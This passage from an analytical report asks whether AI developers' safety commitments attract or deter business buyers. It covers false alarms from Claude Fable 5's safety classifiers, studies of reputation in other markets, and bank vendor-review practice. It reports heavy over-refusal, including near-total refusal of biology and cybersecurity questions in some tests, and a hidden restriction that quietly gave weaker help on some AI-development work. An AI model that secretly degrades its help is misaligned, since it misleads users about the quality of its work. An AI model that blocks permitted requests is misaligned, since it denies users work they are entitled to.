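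### Why a customer might prefer a less cautious developer

When Anthropic gives up revenue for safety, a buyer may conclude that it is careful, but also that it will put something else ahead of the buyer's work next time. The more sincere the commitment, the more reason the buyer has to expect this. So a developer's willingness to give up revenue makes its safety record believable, but also makes it a less accommodating supplier. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's usage restrictions for this kind of reason.

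Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) describes the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 as a control that customers depend on but don't operate. Anthropic decides what they cover and how sensitive they are, with no real public oversight. A bank's security chief has to answer to regulators for how the bank uses the model, but can't adjust these settings or stop Anthropic from changing them.

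Anthropic expected some customers to object to its caution. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company thought its rule on storing data could endanger its business, especially if competitors did not adopt the same rule. If all developers imposed a given restriction, customers could not avoid it by switching to a competitor.

### False alarms on Claude Fable 5

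Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as its most capable model for general use. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened each request. If they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average and conceded that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

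Some of the false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only that band. For Fable 5, the company made the margin much larger than in any earlier release.

Even an accurate classifier will mostly interrupt innocent people if attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it stops 99 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. The developer can block fewer harmless requests by building a more precise classifier, which takes time, or by letting more attacks through.

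The 5% figure combines justified blocks with false alarms, and it averages over customers who do very different work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from outside testers. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Fable 5 handed about 8% of its tasks to Opus 4.8. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI found that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. Its score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Classifiers that an insurance company might never notice could therefore make the model useless for a laboratory's main work.

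Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted because a false alarm can come at any step. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 200-step task has an 18% chance of at least one interruption. This is awkward for Anthropic, which advertised that Fable 5's lead over its other models grew with task length.

The closest thing to a published false-alarm rate comes from biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, then retrained the classifier in August on more detailed rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85% in the company's tests. By Anthropic's later standard, Fable 5 could have answered most of the biology requests that had been blocked. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker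 model, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A drug company that wanted it for those purposes needed special access.

Programmers also saw more false alarms after the export controls. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Its customers were therefore interrupted more often to block something an attacker could do with another model. However, Anthropic made this change under government pressure, so its own commitments don't fully explain the extra interruptions.

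Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers also check files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Customers whose software calls the model directly have to set up the switch to a weaker model themselves, and until they do, a blocked request gets no answer. To deter coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests it blocks before the model writes anything, including those it flags for biology.

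Fable 5 launched with one hidden restriction. When it detected certain work on building advanced language models, it gave weaker help without telling the user, according to Silicon Canals. After protests, Anthropic made the restriction visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff." A hidden restriction probably puts customers off more than a visible one, because customers who get a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or the developer restricted it.

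It is unclear how much these false alarms cost Anthropic in sales. Mowshowitz's explanation of the company's slow third quarter mentions data retention but not false alarms. A customer who left because of blocked requests would also fit the indifference view, since a model that won't answer is a worse product. The aversion view predicts something different only for customers who object to the developer's power to refuse them, even when it has rarely done so.

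### Restrictions that reassure customers

In its defence, Anthropic estimates that holding Fable 5 back until it had better biology safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Fable 5 also came first on Artificial Analysis' index with the answers from Opus 4.8 included. But customers could go to a rival instead of waiting. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 led Fable 5 by one percentage point on the tasks Fable 5 completed itself, and by two points when the tasks Fable 5 handed over were included, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

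Restrictions can also reassure buyers without giving them any more reason to choose Claude than the catastrophe research did. A bank that never asks for help with hacking loses little when Anthropic blocks such requests. It is also safer if criminals can't get that help, but it gets this benefit whichever model it buys.

A firm has more reason to value restrictions when they apply to its own accounts and suppliers. An employer may be glad that its staff, or a thief with a stolen password, can't use the company's account to build malware. Forrester also warns that any software supplier could switch on a model as powerful as Fable 5 before its customers had assessed it. A firm that found its payroll provider had done this might well prefer the model with more safeguards.

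Anthropic's later work with customers suggests that many of them accept monitoring if they keep control of it. Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers. The system lets customers store their own data while Anthropic's software scans it for misuse and sends any warnings to the customers' staff. Businesses told Anthropic that they had long monitored their own employees and wanted help monitoring AI agents. One bank welcomed keeping "custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection". Anthropic selected these statements, so they don't show how common the attitude is. If it is common, a developer can overcome much of customers' aversion with better product-level assurance and keep most of its safeguards.

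### Where the three views disagree

The three views make different predictions about what buyers do.

| Question | If a safety reputation wins customers | If customers are indifferent | If a safety stance puts customers off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two models match on performance, price and contract terms. Which do buyers choose? | The one from the developer with the better safety record | Either | The one from the developer that reserves fewer powers over its use |
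| What do buyers ask about a developer's safety work before they sign? | Whether the developer does it well | Nothing beyond what a law or certificate requires | Whether it lets the developer refuse, monitor or withhold |
| A developer weakens a safety commitment and its product stays the same. What do customers do? | Some leave or spend less | They carry on as before | Some join or spend more |
| A developer reserves a new power to refuse requests but hardly ever uses it. What do customers do? | Some cautious buyers join | They carry on as before | Some leave |

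A safety reputation may attract some kinds of customers and put off others. If a developer's caution won it 50 banks and lost it 50 drug companies that spent the same amount, its total sales would not change. Anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that customers were indifferent, even though all 100 had changed supplier because of the developer's caution.

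## What studies of other industries found about reputation and contracts

Sellers with good reputations usually have better products too, so it is hard to tell which of the two buyers are paying for, both in other markets and in Anthropic's sales. A few studies of other markets have separated the two. They cover different kinds of evidence a buyer might have about a supplier: its past performance, its apparent good intentions, or a certificate from an outside body. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalents are years of reliable service, published safety policies and research, and security certificates for its products.

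### A record of past performance

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports the cleanest experiment. A dealer in vintage postcards, who had a net score of more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative, put together pairs of similar lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established name and the other under one of seven new names with no ratings. He described the goods, answered the emails and posted the parcels under every name, so buyers saw little difference except the seller's record.

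Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more under the established name, or $1.23 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from just below zero to about 19%. The established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names 56%. Past customers may explain part of the gap. People who had rated the dealer before the experiment made up 24% of the bidders on lots under his own name and 11% on the others, and they may have trusted their own experience more than his score.

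The score recorded whether a seller had described goods honestly and delivered them, so it is much more like an AI developer's record on outages and errors than the developer's record on safety research.

Organisations that buy something more complicated may reward a good record in ways that don't show up in the price. Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, studied 230 projects by 125 Indian custom software firms. Olken (2008) explains in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1* that nobody knows how hard such a project is until work begins, and that each side can blame the other when it runs over budget. The two sides therefore choose a contract that settles in advance who pays for an overrun. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier pays, so if it charges $1 million for a job that costs $1.3 million, it loses $300,000. Under a time-and-materials contract,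 the client pays for the extra hours and has to trust that the supplier needed them.

Banerjee and Duflo's model predicts that clients will agree more readily to time-and-materials contracts with firms they have hired before. It predicts the same for older firms, because bad firms tend to go out of business. The evidence supported the view that reputation matters, since both the original contracts and the outcomes of later renegotiation varied with firm characteristics that plausibly go with a good reputation.

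A supplier's age and its past work for the same client are indirect measures of its record. Older firms' contracts may differ because those firms are more skilled or get different projects. Greater wealth is a less likely explanation, because richer firms can more easily bear the risk of a fixed price. A client that rehires a firm is also relying partly on its own experience with that firm, which a new customer of an AI developer doesn't have.

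AI developers already sell much of their service on something like time and materials, because customers who pay by the token pay even if the model doesn't finish the job. If the Indian pattern carries over, a trusted developer might get easier terms elsewhere in the contract, such as a lower cap on its liability. Comparing prices or market shares would not reveal that benefit.

Iyer and Schoar, in *Contracting when enforcement is weak*, also found that firms managed risk through the terms of a deal. Indian pen wholesalers who printed pens to order risked being left with pens made for one customer. They asked for money up front instead of charging more for the risk. The payment covered only 40% of production costs, and social norms and concern for reputation helped to secure the rest. In this case the seller had to trust the buyer, but the price was again a poor measure of how much trust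 was involved.

### A show of good intentions

Much of a developer's safety reputation comes from things it does for people who aren't its customers. The closest evidence on whether buyers reward this is about corporate social responsibility. Flammer (2018), in *Competing for government procurement contracts*, compared ratings of American public companies with the federal contracts they won between 1992 and 2013, using 27,062 yearly observations. The ratings came from KLD, an investment advisory firm, and counted a company's strengths in its treatment of employees, customers, the environment and society at large. One additional strength was associated with 8.8% more contract dollars the following year, after Flammer controlled for company size, profits, political donations and differences between companies that didn't change over time.

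A company might take on social projects because business is already going well, so Flammer also used a change that companies had not chosen. During the period, five states passed laws that let directors consider the interests of employees, communities and others besides shareholders. Companies incorporated in those states gained about a quarter of a point on the index, and Flammer estimated that a full point increased contracts by 7.5%. Anthropic's duty goes further than these laws because, as a public benefit corporation, it is required to balance such interests.

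This second estimate is valid only if the laws affected contracts through social responsibility alone, but they could also have changed how directors ran their companies in general. The direction of the effect is also more trustworthy than the exact percentages, including the 8.8%. Only about a third of the observations had any federal contracts, and Flammer added one to every total before taking logarithms so that the zeros could stay in. With that method, the size of the estimate depends partly on the unit used to count the money.

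Flammer argues that officials take social responsibility as a sign that a supplier won't exploit them when something comes up that the contract doesn't cover. She inferred this trust rather than measured it, but the effect appears mostly where officials would need to trust the supplier. In the table, the estimates on the left are statistically distinguishable from zero and those on the right are not. Cost-plus contracts, in which the government reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a fee, leave the government as exposed as the Indian software firms' clients were under time-and-materials contracts.

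| Effect found | Extra contract dollars per point | No clear effect | Extra contract dollars per point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newer suppliers | 8.4% | Long-standing suppliers | 2.3% |
| More competitive industries | 9.4% | Less competitive industries | 3.6% |
| Multi-year contracts | 6.3% | Single-year contracts | 2.5% |
| Large contracts | 7.8% | Small contracts | 0.9% |
| Cost-plus contracts | 6.5% | Fixed-price contracts | 2.3% |
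| Civilian agencies | 7.1% | Department of Defense | 1.7% |

The defence data fit an effect of up to about 6% as well as no effect, so they do not prove that the Pentagon is indifferent. Flammer suggests that politics has more influence on defence contracts, that arms makers have few competitors to stand out from, and that officials may find social responsibility less convincing in a company that makes weapons.

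Flammer also found that work for the environment, local communities and society at large helped companies win contracts more than good treatment of employees and customers did. She argues that such work is a stronger signal because the company has less obvious reason to do it for profit. By the same reasoning, a developer's work to stop terrorists from using its models could impress a buyer who doesn't directly benefit from it. This finding is the best support from outside AI for the view that a safety reputation wins customers.

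However, buyers may be responding to publicity. *CSR communication and firms’ ability to win public procurement contracts* studied large listed companies in France between 2007 and 2015 and found that those that communicated more about their social responsibility won more public contracts. This is a correlation, and companies that publicise their good works may also do more of them or put more effort into their bids. But if communication itself wins contracts, an AI developer could get much of the benefit through good publicity.

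### A certificate

A certificate gives the buyer narrower information, but the buyer doesn't have to rely on the supplier's own claims. ISO 9001 is an international standard for how a company manages quality. An outside auditor checks that the company has suitable procedures and follows them, but doesn't test the quality of each product. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had higher sales.

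*The effects of adopting internationals standards*, a review hosted by the World Bank, lists similar findings on sales for American and Greek companies. It also cites a study of Korean food firms whose sales grew rapidly right after they obtained a food safety certificate. The timing suggests customers were responding to the certificate, because better management would probably take longer to affect sales.

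None of these companies received its certificate at random. A company may seek one because it plans to expand, or because a large customer has promised an order once it is certified. Matching cannot account for these reasons if researchers don't observe them. The studies also compare companies with and without certificates. If every frontier developer holds the same security certificates, those certificates may bring in sales for all of them without giving any one developer an advantage.

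Some researchers count certificates as part of a supplier's reputation, as Rathinam (2004) did for Indian software firms in *Determinants of Inter-Firm Contractual Relations*, alongside age and repeat business. For AI, this would combine a developer's safety work with assurance for individual products, and some evidence suggests that buyers treat the two as substitutes. Resnick and colleagues summarise 15 earlier studies of eBay, two of which looked at goods that experts sometimes grade. Comic book buyers paid more to sellers with better reputations, especially for comics that had not been professionally graded. Bad seller ratings made a sports card less likely to sell, but not if it had been professionally graded. Outside tests of AI models might similarly make buyers rely less on the developer's reputation.

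### After something goes wrong

Resnick's team also tested the effect of negative reviews. They bought lots from three of the new sellers and left one or two negative reviews for each, complaining that the goods weren't as described. The dealer then sold 35 more matched pairs. Sellers with bad reviews sold 40% of their lots and those without sold 46%, a gap that could easily be due to chance in so small a sample. When both lots in a pair sold, the team found no sign that bad reviews lowered the price.

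The team's best guess is that most buyers never saw the reviews. The listing showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and buyers had to click through to see more. A later study by Cabral and Hortaçsu supports this guess. It found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003. Bad ratings can lower prices substantially when buyers notice them. In a study of collectible coins, a third negative rating cut the price by 11%. Similarly, a developer that weakens a safety policy in a long document may lose few customers until somebody points out the change to them.

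Flammer found that social responsibility no longer helped companies win contracts once they were involved in accounting scandals, which cast doubt on their honesty. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be evidence that it had misled people about its safety work, which could harm it more than an ordinary model failure.

### How far the findings apply to AI developers

AI developers replace their models every few months, so a record of few errors with one model may be a poor guide to the next. The eBay dealer never sold the same lot twice either, but his ratings were useful because they described his conduct, which stayed the same from lot to lot. Similarly, a developer's record of warning customers about changes or admitting faults could remain useful when it releases a new model, though the model's accuracy would need fresh tests. A developer also has more to lose than an eBay seller,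 who can abandon a bad record by registering under a new name.

Customers who can switch easily can punish a careless developer quickly, but they can also start with less trust. In Flammer's data, social responsibility mattered in large, multi-year contracts and had no clear effect in small or short ones. A firm that pays by the token and can leave next week is closer to the second group. If her pattern holds for AI, a safety reputation should matter most when an organisation first makes a large, multi-year commitment to a developer, and matter less as the customer gets to know the supplier. Among federal suppliers, social responsibility stopped mattering after about ten years, but firms that use a model all day may learn what they need much sooner.

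Even a premium as large as the one on eBay would deter only carelessness that customers discover soon enough. In the earlier example, careful work costs 10, careless work costs 8 and the interest rate is 10% a year. A profit of 8.1% over cost would then keep a developer careful if customers discovered lapses within three years, but not if they took four.

The worst failures are even harder to assess because there is no record of them. A developer with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would still have about a 95% chance of avoiding one for five years, so a clean record is as weak evidence about catastrophes as a short trial is about rare errors. A buyer who cares about such failures has to judge a developer by its precautions and apparent intentions, which makes Flammer's study more relevant here than the eBay experiment. But unlike Anthropic's usage restrictions, the strengths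 in her index, such as good treatment of employees, did not limit what the government could do with its purchases.

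## What regulated firms check before they sign

A buyer can judge a developer by its precautions only if it asks about them. A regulated firm would normally ask during its vendor review (the security, legal and risk checks it makes before signing with a supplier). Suppose an American bank wants an AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as write text, to answer customers' questions about their accounts and book appointments. Its customer service department has tried several models and narrowed the choice to two.

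That department can't buy either model on its own. Security, privacy, risk and legal staff each examine the purchase, and typically any of them can block it or send it to a senior executive or committee. Banks divide these powers differently. FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, intended its review of AI suppliers for procurement, information technology and data privacy staff (*Financial Services and AI*, 2024).

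Regulators strongly influence what banks ask their suppliers. In June 2023 three federal agencies, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on suppliers. Under the guidance, a bank remains responsible for work it hands to a supplier and should match its checks to the risk. *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), by the Consumer Bankers Association and three other industry groups, draws on a meeting that included JPMorgan Chase, PNC and Anthropic. Banks at the meeting said they cite the guidance when a supplier is slow to answer questions about its finances, legal compliance, security, incident reporting and other key policies. A bank could ask for an AI developer's safety policy as one of those key policies, but it doesn't have to.

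The agencies proposed new guidance in September 2026. Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that the agencies thought banks had turned the 2023 examples into checklists and read the text as a warning against newer suppliers. They extended the comment period in November, so the 2023 version still applies. The proposed change would help young AI companies whether or not they are careful.

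Since January 2025, banks in the European Union have had to comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). They must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For critical functions, those contracts must let the bank and its regulators audit the supplier, and the bank must have a plan for leaving the supplier. DORA is meant to keep financial firms running when their technology fails, so it gives a bank more reason to ask an AI developer about outages than about alignment research.

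### How the use decides the level of scrutiny

The bank starts by writing down what the agent may do. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for judging banks' AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence". Under it, controls can tighten as the consequences of failure grow. A simple program that can start payments might need more control than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Only one of the framework's sixteen components is about outside suppliers. Most of the others concern the bank's own work, such as testing, human oversight and internal audit.

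Examiners may also consider whether the bank relies on its own model or someone else's, according to The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. This concerns the bank's dependence on a supplier, which is just as great when the supplier is a careful developer.

Under FS-ISAC's *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024), which staff from Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and other firms helped to write, a bank scores its project from 1 to 3 in five areas: the use itself, how closely it connects to the business, confidential data, resilience and potential for exposure. The highest score determines how many questions the supplier gets, so a single 3 leads to the longest questionnaire even if the other four scores are 1.

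None of the five scores depends on who made the model. Our bank's agent will talk to customers, so both developers on the shortlist get the longest questionnaire, however good their safety records. But FS-ISAC lets each bank add and remove questions, so a bank could ask a developer it trusts fewer questions.

### What the questionnaires ask

FS-ISAC's guide names 17 topics across its three levels. Each level includes the questions from the levels below it.

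| Level | Typical use | Topics it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Research or education | Basic risks of generative AI, data privacy notices, which underlying model the product uses, information security, connections to other software, suppliers' own suppliers |
| 2 | Business processes, or prompts with confidential data | Legal and regulatory compliance, management of vulnerabilities, model validation, moderation by the vendor |
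| 3 | Content for customers, or critical processes | Data retention, management of changes, audit validation, security settings, logs, prevention of data loss, technical integration |

None of the 17 topics is about the AI developer's safety work as a company. The closest, model validation and moderation, concern how the product behaves. A bank buying a finished chatbot from a software company might not know whose model it uses, but it can find out by asking about the underlying model. Staff with an opinion of that developer could then act on it.

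Many firms use the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire, or SIG, from the membership organisation Shared Assessments. Its several hundred questions cover about twenty areas, and AI has been one of them since the 2025 edition, according to Rescana, a company that sells vendor-review software. Mitratech's *SIG 2026* describes AI governance as a standard requirement in the 2026 edition, which added no new areas.

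Questions in the AI section of a vendor review can still be ordinary. ProcessUnity, another maker of vendor-review software, added an AI section with eight controls in March 2026. One covers whether the supplier logs every version of its models, and another covers whether its AI systems follow privacy and data-retention rules. ACS Center's *AI Vendor Assessment Toolkit* includes questions about human oversight and the sources of training data, as well as a request for references from clients in a similar industry. A reference is evidence of reputation, but like the eBay dealer's ratings, it concerns how well the supplier has served its customers.

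The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a questionnaire for AI, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). This version, from June 2026, has 320 questions, and the controls behind it have 247 objectives in 18 areas, according to Virtualization Review (2026). An earlier version of those controls included ethics committees and regular assessments of a system's effects on society, according to Tripwire, a security company. Both concern the developer as a whole. However, the questionnaire is partly a self-assessment tool for suppliers, and a company can truthfully report that it has an ethics committee even if the committee has never stopped a release.

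The forms therefore suggest that regulated buyers mostly pay for product-level assurance. Reputation may still have some effect, because FS-ISAC leaves each bank to draw its own conclusion from the answers. If two developers both give acceptable answers, a reviewer who thinks one is more careful can recommend it without asking about alignment.

### Data terms and certificates

The bank's privacy office asks which customer data will reach the developer, how long the developer will keep it, who can read it and whether the developer will train models on it. The bank writes much of this into the contract. For the rest, it relies heavily on outside auditors, because it can't inspect every supplier's offices and systems itself. A hospital must also sign an agreement with any supplier that handles patients' information on its behalf, under HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

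| Instrument | What it gives the buyer | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2 report | An accountant's opinion on the supplier's security controls, and sometimes on availability or privacy. A Type 2 report covers how well they worked over several months | How the model behaves |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Evidence that the supplier has a system for managing information security risks | Whether a particular attack would succeed, and anything outside the certificate's stated scope |
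| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Evidence that the supplier has a similar system for AI, with assigned responsibilities and risk assessments | Whether a particular model is safe |
| HIPAA agreement | Promises to protect patients' information, limit its use and report breaches | Whether the model's medical answers are right |
| No-training clause | A promise not to train models on the customer's data | How long the developer stores the data and who may read it |
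| Indemnity | Cover for certain claims by outsiders, commonly over copyright in the model's answers | The buyer's own losses from a wrong answer |
| Liability cap | A known limit on what the supplier will pay, which mainly protects the supplier | Any loss above the limit |

ISO/IEC 42001 has the most overlap with developer-level safety work, because an auditor looks at how the company manages AI and not just at its servers. But the standard only requires a sound process, so a certified developer can still make a properly documented decision to release a model that a more cautious developer would hold back.

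Buyers do at least ask about AI management. Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire* maps its questions to ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 27001, among other standards. A bank that uses the SIG may therefore accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as an answer to some of them, but that doesn't mean it would refuse a supplier without one.

### Testing a model that its developer cannot fully explain

Next, the bank's model-risk staff check whether the model works well enough for the job and what could go wrong, as they have long done for credit scoring and fraud detection. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced new guidance on such models in April, but the guidance excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. The November framework gives examiners a basis for reviewing generative AI but puts no new requirements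 on banks.

A firm's staff can run their own tests and ask the developer for its test results. The Consumer Bankers Association and its co-authors doubt that the developer's answers can ever be complete. Developers update their models continuously, the models may behave differently in different settings, and even a supplier acting in good faith may be unable to explain how its system works in the detail banks are used to.

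Under the 2023 guidance, a bank that can't get the information it wants should document what is missing, understand the risk and consider ways to reduce it. A safety reputation probably has its best chance of influencing the decision here, because the bank has to decide whether to go ahead knowing there is something it can't check.

A developer's reputation would be awkward to record in the file, though. Under the guidance, the bank should look for ways to reduce the risk, and a limit on what the agent can do is easier to show an examiner than a favourable opinion of its developer. The Consumer Bankers Association complains that examiners face no consequences for demanding too much paperwork but could damage their careers by missing a serious risk. If so, bank staff have good reason to prefer evidence they can show an examiner.

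### What the lawyers negotiate

The legal department tries to turn what the bank has learned into terms it can enforce. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) recommends writing the agent's permitted actions into the contract. An agent like our bank's might be allowed to answer account questions and schedule appointments, but not to waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability for a claim. The paper also recommends setting the exact point at which the agent must stop and ask a person. These terms are the law firm's advice and go beyond anything the OCC requires.

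Such limits reduce how much the bank has to trust the developer. If the bank's own systems prevent the agent from issuing refunds, an attacker can't manipulate it into issuing one. The agent could still give a customer false information about a loan, because the bank can't take away its ability to write.

Banks don't always get the terms they ask for. The trade groups argue that a few cloud companies and AI developers dominate the market, so banks "cannot credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere". This seems to conflict with Ramp's view that switching between Anthropic and OpenAI costs very little, but both can be true if the other developer refuses the same requests. The trade groups also want examiners to stop criticising banks for lacking information they couldn't obtain, which gives them a motive to stress how little bargaining power banks have.

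If neither developer on a bank's shortlist will share its internal test results, the bank can't reward the one with the better results. It can only compare what each chooses to publish. A developer that opened its records to banks could gain an advantage from its safety work, but customers would be rewarding it for access as much as for the work.

### Monitoring after the signature

FS-ISAC advises banks to repeat the assessment periodically, because the model and its uses will change. The trade groups want banks to monitor suppliers continuously and to have "circuit breakers", meaning controls, contract rights and backup plans that let a bank cut off a failing system and carry on with another supplier or by hand.

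Good monitoring makes a more reliable model worth less to the bank. Suppose the agent fails twice a year and each failure costs the bank $5,000 an hour until somebody stops it. If staff take 24 hours to notice, the bank loses $240,000 a year. If an alarm stops the agent within an hour, the bank loses $10,000 a year. A model from a more careful developer that failed half as often would save the bank $120,000 a year without the alarm, but only $5,000 with it.

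This works only for failures that an alarm can detect and the bank can stop in time. If the agent sends a customer's records to a stranger, stopping the agent an hour later doesn't recover them. The trade groups also admit that good tools for continuous monitoring are still at an early stage. So banks now have more reason to care how a developer works than they will if those tools improve.

### Buying through a cloud company

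Our bank could avoid part of the review by buying the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, since it has probably approved one of them already. Dario Amodei used this as a selling point at an Amazon event in Washington in 2024. "Someone who uses Claude through AWS doesn't have to rely on Anthropic's security," he said, according to CIO Dive. He added that customers might well wonder about the security of a company only three and a half years old, and that he would too in their place.

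Anthropic is much bigger now, but the arrangement still affects a review in the same way. The bank can rely on Amazon's record for the part that most questionnaires cover in most detail, so it needs to know less about Anthropic. But Amodei said Anthropic was responsible for making sure that its models didn't make things up or reveal private data, and Amazon's certificates don't help the bank with that.

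Regulators could widen this effect. When a bank buys through Amazon, Anthropic may count as a supplier's supplier. The 2023 guidance leaves open whether a bank must watch such a company more closely when its work is essential to the service, as the model is here. The banks at the trade groups' meeting generally wanted to check only how well their direct suppliers manage their own suppliers. If regulators agreed, a bank that buys through Amazon could examine Amazon's procedures and have no duty to examine Anthropic. DORA takes the opposite approach, and some people at the meeting criticised its requirements on subcontractors as too demanding for banks.

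### Evaluators inside the developer

A bank can't send its own staff to check whether a developer keeps its safety promises, but Anthropic is trying to have outsiders do something similar. On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and on 18 September Anthropic announced an agreement with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can follow a model through training, question staff and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

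A buyer might doubt how independent Accenture can be. Anthropic is paying for its work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, though Anthropic says governments or a common pool should provide the money in the long term. The two companies also sell together, and Anthropic earlier announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. On the day of the evaluation agreement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture doesn't appear to meet.

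METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, looks more independent. It takes no money from AI companies or their executives, although critics such as the former White House adviser David Sacks point to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They can't see the design of the models, and they can't see customers' data, which would reassure a bank. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove passages only in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

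Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal authority, whereas Anthropic invited METR in. Still, a bank's risk staff would recognise the idea, and a METR report would give them an outsider's account of how the developer behaves when it isn't talking to customers, which they have never had from a questionnaire.

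Buyers don't seem to require any of this yet. Neither the American guidance nor DORA requires it, and FS-ISAC published its guide more than two years before the first agreement. Such a requirement would also be hard to write into a contract. A bank can ask for a SOC 2 Type 2 report because accountants know what one contains, but Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

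It is also not clear that customer demand started the programme. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable and notes that it signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside evaluators or auditors. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that they had less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. If buyers ever ask for embedded evaluation, they will have to check its terms, because otherwise a developer that shows its evaluators very little will pass as easily as one that shows them nearly everything.

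### AI certificates and insurance

Banks would like to rely more on certificates for these checks. The trade groups ask regulators to support common standards and certification, so that each bank doesn't have to investigate the same few suppliers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which hopes to combine certificates with insurance, connects its own standard for AI agents to cover against losses the agents cause. In its *Response to Consultation*, AIUC agreed with a list of AI risks from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The list includes bad data, worsening performance, cyberattacks and dependence on a few suppliers. A bank using a certificate built around such risks would mainly learn about the agent it was buying.

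Insurance may matter more as lawsuits increase. A report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, cited in an American Banker opinion article, found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard policies leave significant gaps in cover. The guidance that regulators proposed in September also deals with insurance and indemnities, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026).

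Insurers could put a price on a developer's care, which questionnaires don't do. An insurer with thousands of customers would see which developers' models led to the most claims. If a bank's expected claims were $100,000 a year with one model and $50,000 with another, an insurer that passed on the difference would give the bank a reason to pay up to $50,000 more a year for the safer one. There is little sign yet that insurers charge by developer or that banks refuse to buy uninsured models. If insurers did start charging by developer, the discount would reflect only the losses they cover, not catastrophes elsewhere.

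## What surveys and spending show about why firms choose a model

A bank uses a vendor review to decide whether it may buy from a developer, but the review doesn't explain why the bank's customer service department wanted that developer's model. Pollsters, investors and research firms have asked technology buyers for their reasons, and payment records show what firms went on to buy.

### The reasons buyers give

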